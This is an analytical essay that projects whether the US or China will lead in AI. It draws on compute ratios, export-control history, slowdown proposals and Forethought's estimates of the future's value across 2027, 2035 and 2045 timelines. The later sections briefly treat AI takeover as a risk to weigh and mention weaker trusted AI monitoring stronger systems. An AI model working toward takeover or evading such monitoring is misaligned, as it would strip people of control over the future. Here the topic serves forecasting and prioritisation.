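The AI Futures Project argues strongly that the US will win if the explosion comes in 2027 or 2028, and agrees that China would be "in a strong position" if it came in the 2030s. It thinks China may make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or only by the late 2030s if the US strictly enforces its controls.

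Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028, both with an American company in front. In the first, the US has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by deploying them more widely. The paper's introduction says China might overtake the US in the second scenario, but the full description still has China slightly behind.

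A 12-month lead by the end of 2028 is believable, but 24 months would be extraordinary. China is about 6.5 months behind now, and its lag can grow by at most one month per month. To be 24 months behind by then, it would have to make only 6.5 months' worth of American progress in two years. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the US about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At the growth rate implied by the Institute for Progress, that amounts to a lead of 11 months, even if fast-following stops completely. A two-year lead would require a ratio of about 169 to 1. Anthropic expects AI that helps with research to widen the gap further, but it would have to widen it a lot to produce a two-year lead.

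Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers, and the policies it recommends would limit their access to chips, stop them from copying its models and promote American AI abroad. This interest is a reason for caution about the claim that those policies determine which of the two futures occurs, though it doesn't make the scenarios wrong.

Rhodium Group's thought experiment for 2035 also has two outcomes, "Winning" and "Game Over". In the first, the US and its partners pool their demand and production to create a market larger than China's, and keep a lead in total compute. In the second, Washington alienates its partners and relaxes export controls under Chinese pressure, while power shortages limit American data centres. By 2035, China has achieved a breakthrough comparable to EUV, though not necessarily mass production.

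Rhodium calls these two scenarios a choice, not a prediction, so it gives neither a probability. China could win in Rhodium's sense, by supplying much of the world's AI economy, while an American company still had the best model. The scenarios are mainly useful here for showing what would push relative growth above or below 1 if AI research isn't automated before 2035. Rhodium notes that self-improving AI systems could widen the American compute advantage, while the end of the investment boom could give China time to catch up.

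### Published probabilities

Forethought's note includes explicit probabilities from Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, who made separate estimates.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor: US gets a decisive strategic advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Taylor: China gets a decisive strategic advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| MacAskill: US, not China, wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |
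| MacAskill: some country gets a decisive strategic advantage | 90% | 75% | 60% |

These four estimates don't all measure the same thing. A country can win the race to AGI without gaining the ability to dominate everyone else, so Taylor's 35% and MacAskill's 50% don't directly conflict. Multiplying the probabilities in MacAskill's two rows gives a fairer comparison, assuming the winner is equally likely to gain a decisive advantage whichever country wins.

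| Chance of a decisive strategic advantage | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Taylor | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| US, MacAskill | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| China, Taylor | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| China, MacAskill | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Neither, Taylor | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Neither, MacAskill | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The two estimates for the US are within five percentage points of each other in every scenario. The main disagreement is about China and whether any country would dominate. Taylor makes China the favourite in 2045, although the main text of the note describes the US and China as about equally likely to be ahead. If one of them gains a decisive advantage, Taylor's figures imply that the chance of it being the US is 89% in 2027, 65% in 2035 and 41% in 2045.

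None of these numbers comes from a detailed model. Forethought calls the note rough, and Taylor prefaces the figures for both countries with "say". Taylor and MacAskill also worked on the same note, so their agreement about the US is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Their figures are most useful for showing how quickly two informed people think the American advantage will fade.

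Each of these probabilities assumes a particular date. To get an overall probability that the US is ahead when AI research becomes automated, a forecaster has to weight them by the chance of each timeline. With MacAskill's figures, someone who gives the short, medium and long scenarios 50%, 30% and 20% should put that probability at about 82%. Someone who gives them 20%, 30% and 50% should put it at 68%. Even this large disagreement about timelines changes the overall probability by only 14 points.

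### A worked estimate

A reasonable estimate is that the US has about a 95% chance of leading in 2027, since most of that year's chips are already on order. China could still lead if American companies paused for long enough or a Chinese laboratory made an important discovery, though theft alone wouldn't put it ahead. It is hard to justify giving China much more than a 5% chance.

For the later dates, one approach is to choose a few paths for relative growth, estimate each country's chances on each path and take the weighted average. The table assumes that the laboratory ratio is still 16 to 1 at the end of 2030. The weights and the chances of leading are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

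| Relative growth after 2030 | Weight | US to China in 2035 | US ahead in 2035 | US to China in 2045 | US ahead in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 16 to 1 | 95% | 16 to 1 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 6.4 to 1 | 90% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 2.1 to 1 | 65% | 1 to 27 | 10% |
| Weighted average | | | 87% | | 60% |

The last row before the average shows that assuming constant growth rates gives implausible results over long periods. China is unlikely to end up with 27 times as much compute as the US, because its growth would slow long before then. The exact ratio hardly matters, though, since China would also be the strong favourite at 3 to 1.

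These averages assume that compute will keep deciding who leads. Making the same allowance for a decisive omission as before (50% for 2035 and 75% for 2045) lowers the American figures to about 69% and 53%. For 2035, an allowance of 25% seems more plausible because much of today's chip industry will still be in place, and it gives 78%. About 75% seems reasonable for 2035, between MacAskill's 80% and the 65% that Taylor's figures imply.

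The estimate for 2045 depends much more on the weights than the estimate for 2035 does. Swapping the weights on equal growth and rapid Chinese growth, so that they get 20% and 40%, lowers the average for 2035 from 87% to 81%. It lowers the average for 2045 from 60% to 43%, which makes China the favourite.

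## Policies and events that would change the projection

Some events change the ratio of American to Chinese compute once, as when a country loses access to some of its chips. Others change how fast the ratio grows or shrinks, so their effect compounds. If Chinese compute relative to American compute grew 10% a year faster than expected, the difference would be small by the end of 2027, but after 19 years China's relative compute would be six times what was expected. A policy can therefore help the United States at one date and hurt it at another, which is a common complaint about export controls.

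### Four years of export controls

| Date | American decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to chips such as the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | Tighter |
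| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large-scale renting to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

According to ChinaTalk's *H20 Drama*, Nvidia kept the H20 chip's processing power within US export limits but gave it the best memory available, because the rules did not restrict memory bandwidth. Many Biden officials wanted to act against the chip but ran out of time. The Trump administration banned it with "is-informed" letters, which skip the normal regulatory process, then reversed the ban three months later. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes the reversal to Trump's deal-making, Nvidia's persuasion and China's leverage over critical raw materials.

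The H200 was a larger concession, but Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports of it so that local companies will use domestic chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but the US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that approval would have added about as much compute as China rents in total.

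Washington changed course on chip sales three times in 2025 alone, so a forecast for 2035 shouldn't assume that today's rules will still apply.

### What the rental rule adds to the lead

The November 2026 rule covers foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s. Some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and officials will decide case by case.

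In ChinaTalk's model, stopping an additional 10% of China's rented compute delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The model's headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

The rule should affect China's models less than its compute. Suppose it removed all rented chips, which supply a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. The laboratory ratio would rise from 16:1 to 24:1. If Chinese compute doubles every year, China would need seven months to replace the loss. But better algorithms also raise effective compute, and at the growth rate implied by the Institute for Progress, the loss would set China back only 1.9 months. If fast-following recovered half of that, China's lag would grow by about a month.

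Some companies could lose much more. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source in the article expects Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. If no other Chinese company released a better model than today's before then, China's lag could grow by about six months. That is unlikely because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

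The rule also has gaps. It exempts compute that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the US, so a Chinese company can still rent compute in Virginia. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe.

An extra one to three months of lag by the end of 2027 seems a reasonable central estimate. That much extra lag barely changes the chance that the US leads that year, which was already about 95%, but it widens the US margin.

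### Do controls help now and hurt later?

Export controls immediately reduce China's access to compute, but they may also push it to build its own chip supply chain sooner. If so, the controls would help the US if timelines are short but hurt it if they are long.

There is good evidence of an immediate setback for Chinese developers. Besides Moonshot's expected delays, Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Alibaba's chief executive thinks his company's compute shortage could worsen over the next two years.

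There is also evidence that export controls are pushing Chinese AI developers toward domestic chips. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, while Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. These customers bring chipmakers money, and their engineers will find faults the chipmakers would miss. Early in 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* already questioned the assumption behind American policy that controls would throttle Chinese chip production.

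Defenders of US export controls usually argue that China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips anyway. It set up a national chip fund eight years before the 2022 controls, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years. Stronger evidence is that Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips Washington offered, to protect its own industry, even though Chinese laboratories badly needed them. Looser controls might therefore not have kept China dependent on American chips for long.

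Export controls probably add something to China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips, because they give Chinese companies the same incentive as the government. The government had wanted self-sufficiency more than the companies did. Companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips when they could, and Moonshot is turning to domestic processors only now that it may lose access to foreign ones.

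A rough calculation shows how much controls would have to speed up China's relative growth to cancel their benefit to the US. Suppose controls raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute at the end of 2030 from 16:1 to 24:1, and that without them the ratio of Chinese to American compute would then grow 20% a year. If controls raise that growth to 25%, the US is better off with them until about 2040. If they raise it to 30%, the benefit is gone by the beginning of 2036, and by 2045 China has twice as much compute as the US instead of about the same amount.

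Controls on chipmaking tools have a better balance of benefits and drawbacks than controls on chips. Selling China chips takes customers from Huawei, while selling it lithography machines helps Huawei make more chips. Tool controls create a market for Chinese toolmakers, but those companies first have to learn to make the machines, which can be slow. In memory chips, for example, CXMT has begun producing HBM3, which its South Korean rivals first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

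Even supporters of controls accept that their effect is temporary. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that controls can protect the American advantage until China makes the technology itself, and calls hardware an advantage "for the next several years". On this evidence, strict controls on chips and tools might add a few percentage points to the American chance of leading in 2035. It is uncertain whether they would raise or lower that chance for 2045.

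### Is chip policy too late or irrelevant?

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argues that chip policy matters little on any timeline. If AI takes off before about 2028, new factories will open too late to affect who has the chips. If AI develops gradually, the countries that use it most will benefit most, wherever the chips are made. Chips also tend to go to the highest bidder, so he compares a ban to a large tax, which smugglers and middlemen will pay if the profits are high enough.

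People who work on chip policy persuaded him to change part of this, pointing out that he had left out the years between the two extremes. He agreed that controls imposed in 2025 on chips could affect Chinese models by 2027, and controls on chipmaking tools by about 2030. He also accepted that chips are not an ordinary commodity, partly because a buyer can't fully check them for hidden weaknesses, and that renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them. He concluded that export controls probably matter but remained doubtful about subsidies for chip factories.

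The rental rule supports the correction because it takes away access to chips already installed, so it could delay models planned for the following spring. Manheim's original argument is stronger for new factories and for a date after 2035, when he expects Chinese investment to swamp Western production.

### If the United States slows down

American companies and politicians are debating whether to slow AI development for safety reasons. In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. One policy it considers is limiting the inputs to research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. It concludes that the US would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

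Halving American compute would reduce its ratio to Chinese compute from 16:1 to 8:1 and shorten the lead that compute alone should provide from 13 months to 9.75. Reaching parity would take four halvings, so each removes a quarter of the original lead, regardless of the assumed growth rate. If fast-following removes half of what remains, China's lag falls from 6.5 months to about 4.9.

A cap that stopped American compute from growing would shrink the US lead much more than a single cut would. If Chinese compute kept doubling every year, the US would lose another 3.25 months of its lead each year and be at parity with China in four years.

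Limits on automated research would slow algorithmic progress. If American developers progressed at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their old pace, China would gain six months. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could keep that pace, because so much of their progress depends on following American work. They could still learn from every American model already released, though, and copying would become less useful only as they got close to the frontier. A long slowdown could therefore still erase most of the American lead.

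The other policy would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer to release them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models and perhaps widen it. If fast-following is worth about six months, and American companies hold each model back for six extra months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between released models would nearly disappear, at least at first, and many people would conclude that China had caught up.

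Delays would protect coding models in particular. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and check the results by running the code. But American companies would lose revenue from models they couldn't sell, and would have less to spend on chips. ChinaTalk notes that this revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

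*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks. But in a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. A lead of six to nine months is too short for even one extra year. Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to do so: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

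Critics object to this combination. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites a model of a two-country race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. Amodei's limit assumes that China would keep its pace if the US slowed, so the limit is too strict if ChinaTalk is right.

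Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead, but the country loses that time only if every other leading American company waits too, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would apply to all these companies, and Amodei wants one that makes them wait 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Human researchers could keep working during that period, so the American lead should shrink by less than the length of the wait.

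A joint US-China slowdown looks unlikely for now. Trump has rejected the idea, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### Taiwan, money, theft and new methods

The table applies the lead formula to three large shocks. The assumptions are illustrative, and the last column shows the lead before any fast-following.

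| Event | Assumption | US to China | Lead from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| War or blockade over Taiwan | American compute stops growing for two years while China's grows 1.5-fold a year | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| Collapse in AI investment | American compute grows 1.2-fold a year for three years while China's grows 1.5-fold | 8 to 1 | 10 months |
| Chinese state programme | China pools enough chips to have half as many as the leading American company | 2 to 1 | 3 months |

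A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would hurt the American side most because it depends on TSMC's factories there. American companies would keep the chips they already have, though, so China wouldn't take the lead quickly. The assumption about Chinese growth is also generous, since China would probably lose its rented chips and its supplies of foreign photoresist and spare parts. The effect on the projection for 2035 could be much larger if the fighting destroyed factories that take years to replace. TSMC's plants in Arizona would help, but they make far fewer chips than those in Taiwan.

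A collapse in AI investment would hurt Chinese developers as well as American ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times. But China's technology giants have other income, and the government would probably keep funding chipmakers, so American spending would probably fall further than Chinese spending. A crash would also tend to delay the automation of AI research, and China has a better chance of leading if that automation comes later.

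If China stole a US model's weights (its trained parameters), it would catch up only temporarily, because it would gain no chips. Its lag would take at least six and a half months to return to its present length. The theft would matter most if AI research became automated during that time. China would then have the same AI researcher as the US but, with a 16-to-1 disadvantage in chips, could run only a sixteenth as many copies. If it had also pooled its chips, it could run half as many copies as the US, so theft and pooling together are a greater threat in 2027 than either alone.

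If China stole a US model, export controls would become more important, because chips would be the main advantage the US had left. The rental rule is strict enough to catch large deployments of a stolen model. ChinaTalk also raises the possibility that the rule will lead China to try harder to steal one.

**New methods.** A more efficient method would help China gain on the US only if it stopped working better with more chips, or worked best on chips China could get. Something like the second case has already happened. Somala explains in *Ban the H20* that reasoning models and agents shifted much of the work from training to inference, which means running finished models. The H20 chip was good at inference, and the export controls at the time had focused on training.

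DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is weak evidence that frontier AI needs few chips because, as Gregory Allen told Congress, the figure covers one successful pre-training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. A method that does need few chips is more likely to appear by 2045 than by 2027. The earlier estimate already allows for a decisive factor it may have missed, including such a method, so lowering the chance of an American lead again would count the same risk twice.

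### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

A state programme would change the ratio more than any other event in the table, so China's intentions matter a great deal. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Astral Codex Ten goes further, arguing that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence or self-improving AI, because if they did, they wouldn't be so relaxed about trailing the US by a year or two.

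Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports this view. A government that expected AI research to be automated in 2027, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would want every chip it could get. Accepting slower models now in return for a stronger chip industry makes sense only for a government that expects the contest to last many years. It might also believe its companies can smuggle or rent the chips they need in the meantime, and the rental rule will test that belief.

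Government intentions could change within months. A government can order companies to share chips much faster than it can build factories, and an obvious American breakthrough would give it a reason to do so. The chance of a full national programme is probably no more than about one in ten before the end of 2027, but considerably higher by 2035. Warning signs would be a sudden decision to allow H200 imports, orders for rival companies to merge their training clusters, or top researchers disappearing from public work.

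### How a trailing country might react

CNAS distinguishes the period when the US and China are both pursuing AGI from the period when only one of them is close to it. It advises the US to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China reaches AGI first. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has said that the preparations should include state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese planners have at least as much reason to consider such measures, since the US is ahead.

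*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Cooperation gives both countries the highest growth, but the model's dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. That result assumes a single round, while real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to hold back.

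The projection also depends heavily on whether a trailing government believes that reaching AGI first would give its rival a lasting advantage. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered how the US should respond if China reached AGI first. How seriously they took responses that could escalate a crisis depended on whether they thought China's advantage would last. A Chinese government that trailed the US would be less likely to take such risks if it doubted that AGI would decide everything.

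These reactions make the shocks more likely just as the US gets close to automating AI research. Chinese sabotage in 2027 would be more likely to delay American companies than to put a Chinese company ahead of them. It would therefore reduce the chance that AI research is automated in 2027 more than it would reduce the chance that the US leads if automation does happen that year.

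## Putting the projected leader into an estimate of the future's value

People use forecasts of who will lead partly to decide what to work on. In the January 2026 note that contains their leadership probabilities, Taylor and MacAskill asked whether someone trying to make AI go well can do the most good if AI research is automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected effect of an effort if a given timeline is correct, so the likelihood of that timeline has to be judged separately.

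A common argument is that short timelines have the most leverage, because few people are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Taylor and MacAskill thought the value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one, which may differ between timelines. They therefore estimated how good the future would be on each timeline if AI doesn't take over, using the country that leads as one of the inputs.

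### Four probabilities

The scale runs from 0, the value of the future after an AI takeover, to 1, the best future anyone could achieve. Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, so the value on each timeline is roughly the probability of reaching one. They get it by multiplying the chances of four things:

- avoiding extreme power concentration, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, for example after a coup carried out with AI;
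- avoiding other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics, that cause extinction or leave the survivors with a worse society;
- giving power to enough people with good enough values, meaning values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection;
- avoiding failures of reflection, such as locking in values too early, and failures of bargaining, such as threats or bans that stop groups with different values from each getting most of what they want.

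Each probability is conditional on everything above it on the list having gone well, so the four can be multiplied even if they aren't independent. A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all four conditions hold, is set to 1 on every timeline. If the true chance is lower but the same on all three timelines, it cancels out when comparing them.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
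|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both get their highest estimates for medium timelines. MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's, mostly because he sets a higher bar for which moral values are good enough. He gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, would meet it. This difference matters little for comparing timelines, because the comparison depends only on ratios.

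The focus on near-best futures matters more. For example, *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tentatively predicts fairly high average welfare in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party, but judges that it would miss most possible value. The model would assign that future almost no value. Someone who cares more about avoiding misery than about reaching the best possible outcome would need a different model.

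### Where the leader enters

The choice of leader most explicitly affects the first row. Taylor puts the risk of extreme power concentration at about 50% if China gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the US gains one, Taylor puts the risk at 22% on short timelines, 10% on medium and 7% on long, because slower progress gives people more time to guard against a coup. The 50% figure for China is an assumption of the model, and whether it is fair is a question about Chinese politics.

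For 2035, the risk is 30% × 50% for China plus 55% × 10% for the US, or 20.5%. That leaves a chance of about 80% of avoiding extreme power concentration, as in the table. The same calculation for all three dates gives:

| Taylor's risk of extreme power concentration | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a Chinese decisive advantage | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| After an American decisive advantage | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
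| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance of avoiding it, recalculated | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Chance of avoiding it, as published | 76% | 80% | 75% |

On short timelines, most of the risk comes from an American coup. By 2045, about nine tenths of it comes from China. The total changes little because one risk largely replaces the other. The outlook is best on medium timelines, because the American risk has already fallen far and China is still less likely than the US to lead.

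MacAskill's first row works in a similar way. Applying a 50% risk for China and 10% for the US to his 2035 forecasts (75% that some country dominates, 80% that the US wins) gives a total risk of 13.5%, which leaves exactly his 86.5%. His figures for 2027 and 2045 are identical, although nearly all of the risk in 2027 is American and about three quarters of it in 2045 is Chinese. The higher Chinese risk doesn't make 2045 worse overall because MacAskill also thinks domination by any country is less likely by then.

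Both calculations assign no risk to worlds in which no country dominates, although a small group could still take over one country and later expand its control. This slightly favours long timelines, especially for MacAskill, who gives a world with no dominant country a 40% chance in 2045.

Which country leads also affects the row on values. A future can avoid rule by 20 people and still have only 100 people in charge, and a smaller group is less likely to include anyone with good enough values. Taylor thinks power this concentrated is somewhat more likely on very short timelines, because capability would rise so quickly, and on very long ones, because China is more likely to have an advantage. MacAskill thinks such concentration is much more likely if China gets a decisive advantage first.

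In the last row, it is unclear which leader would be better. Both authors think an open society is generally better at letting good ideas win. But MacAskill, crediting the argument to Taylor, worries that advanced AI could produce ideas so persuasive that only a state with tight control over information could protect people from them, which would favour China. The row on other catastrophes depends more on whether the great powers fight than on which of them is ahead.

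### A mistake in the 2045 figure

Taylor's published inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157 (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40), not the published 0.14. Using the recalculated 72.5% in the first row gives 0.152, which is still above 0.14. Changing the chance of good enough values from 55% to 50% would give 0.14, so the published result may be left over from an earlier draft.

With 0.157, Taylor's medium timeline is about 1.75 times as good as the long one, instead of the 1.93 times in the note. MacAskill's inputs for 2045 give 0.042 instead of the published 0.043, which raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. The corrections don't change the order of the three dates, but they bring the two ratios closer together, with medium timelines now roughly 60% to 75% better than long ones.

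### How much of the gap comes from China?

Forethought says the future is worth less on long timelines mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's gain influence. To test this, suppose that in 2045 China has only a 10% chance of a decisive advantage and the US has 75%, with everything else unchanged. The risk of extreme power concentration falls to about 10% (10% × 50% + 75% × 7%), and the first row rises to about 90%. Taylor's value for 2045 then rises from 0.157 to about 0.19, still well below the 0.27 for 2035.

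Even if extreme power concentration were impossible in 2045, the value would be only 0.21. A forecast of the leader therefore can't make 2045 the best date through the first row alone, however favourable it is to the US.

The next table starts from the 2045 inputs and raises one row at a time to its 2035 level.

| Row raised to its 2035 level | Taylor's value for 2045 | MacAskill's value for 2045 |
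|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| No extreme power concentration | 0.167 | 0.045 |
| No other catastrophe | 0.158 | 0.043 |
| Good enough values | 0.185 | 0.060 |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 0.216 | 0.044 |
| All four | 0.275 | 0.068 |

Most of MacAskill's gap is in the row on values, which he links closely to China. If the US had an 80% chance of winning in 2045, as in 2035, and his estimate for values fully recovered as a result, his value for 2045 would be about 0.064, almost the same as for 2035. So his figures fit Forethought's explanation reasonably well.

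Taylor's estimates fit it less well. More than half of the gap is in the last row, on values. Taylor's main worry there about long timelines is that AI will spread ideas that change people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Taylor also thinks liberal democracy is more likely on medium timelines, which could be partly about China, but doesn't say how much of the drop from 55% to 40% this explains. Giving the US a 75% chance of dominating in 2045 and restoring the row on values would raise Taylor's result only to 0.22.

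Taylor calls the numbers in the last three rows, which have no written calculation, "illegible guesses". Those rows account for nearly nine tenths of Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions add up. A better forecast of who leads would improve the most carefully reasoned row, but that row has a fairly small effect on the result.

The earlier estimates give the US about a 75% chance of leading in 2035 and 53% in 2045. If some country gains a decisive advantage 85% of the time, as Taylor assumes for both dates, and that country is always the leader, the first row becomes 83% for 2035 and 77% for 2045, and the values become about 0.28 and 0.16. Medium timelines are then 1.8 times as good as long ones, almost exactly the ratio that Taylor's own inputs give.

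### Preventing takeover or improving the future

Forethought distinguishes two ways to do good. One is to make an AI takeover less likely, and the other is to make the future better if no takeover happens. Together they give:

gain = (cut in takeover risk × default value of the future) + (chance of avoiding takeover × improvement in value)

The formula uses the default value from the tables, and its chance of avoiding takeover includes the effect of the person's own work. It builds on a model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which approximates the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how well things go for survivors.

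The default value affects how much good it does to reduce the risk of takeover. Suppose a researcher could cut that risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035. To do as much good if automation came in 2027, the researcher would have to cut the risk by about 1.3 points by Taylor's figures, or a little over 1.5 by MacAskill's. If it came in 2045, the cut would have to be about 1.75 points by Taylor's figures, or about 1.6 by MacAskill's.

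Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the condition for 2027. There would be little time to train anyone else, so each would make up a large share of the total effort. Funders, however, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, because it takes time to build organisations and bring in staff. With a slower transition, they might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that are about as good as human ones and still under control.

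Longer timelines also give resources time to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years between the short and medium scenarios. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so there might be less risk left to reduce. Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, it finds that direct work has the most leverage on shorter timelines and funding on longer ones.

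For people who want to improve the future that follows, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, mainly because a better future is worth nothing if AI takes over first, and it expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines. Longer timelines would allow more safety research, and a slower transition would give people more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. On the other hand, current AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so picks up a deep understanding of human values. A later system might be built in a more dangerous way.

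Forethought puts no numbers on this part of the argument. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in 2027 and 85% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth about 1.2 times as much in 2045. A change of leader could easily cancel that small advantage. Many AI safety researchers work at or with the leading American companies, and they would probably have much less influence over a Chinese project or one run by a government. If they were half as able to improve the outcome, that loss would outweigh the better odds of avoiding takeover.

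How the two kinds of work compare also depends on the absolute values, on which Taylor and MacAskill differ widely. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example of an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best possible one. Removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best possible value (20% × 10%). Raising the value of the future from 10% to just 12.5% would add the same amount.

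Likewise, for the 2035 estimates, eliminating a 20% risk of takeover would be worth as much as raising MacAskill's value from 0.068 to 0.085, or Taylor's from 0.27 to 0.34. The increase is much smaller on MacAskill's scale, but people may still not know how to achieve it. MacAskill considers doubt about whether such improvements are feasible the strongest argument against focusing on them.

### How firm is the result for medium timelines?

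Taylor and MacAskill expected at first that the future would be best on long timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds while making the estimate, mainly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese advantage becomes with time. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank short timelines highest. They think the most important idea is that the calculation should include the value of the future.

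Their caution about short timelines is justified. Lowering Taylor's last two probabilities for 2035 by five percentage points each, and raising the same two for 2027 by five, puts 2027 ahead, with a value of 0.25 compared with 0.23 for 2035. The same change would leave 2035 ahead of 2045, the long timeline, and all four probabilities would have to move by about eight points each to bring those two dates level. But nobody can derive these probabilities from evidence, so errors of eight points are entirely possible.

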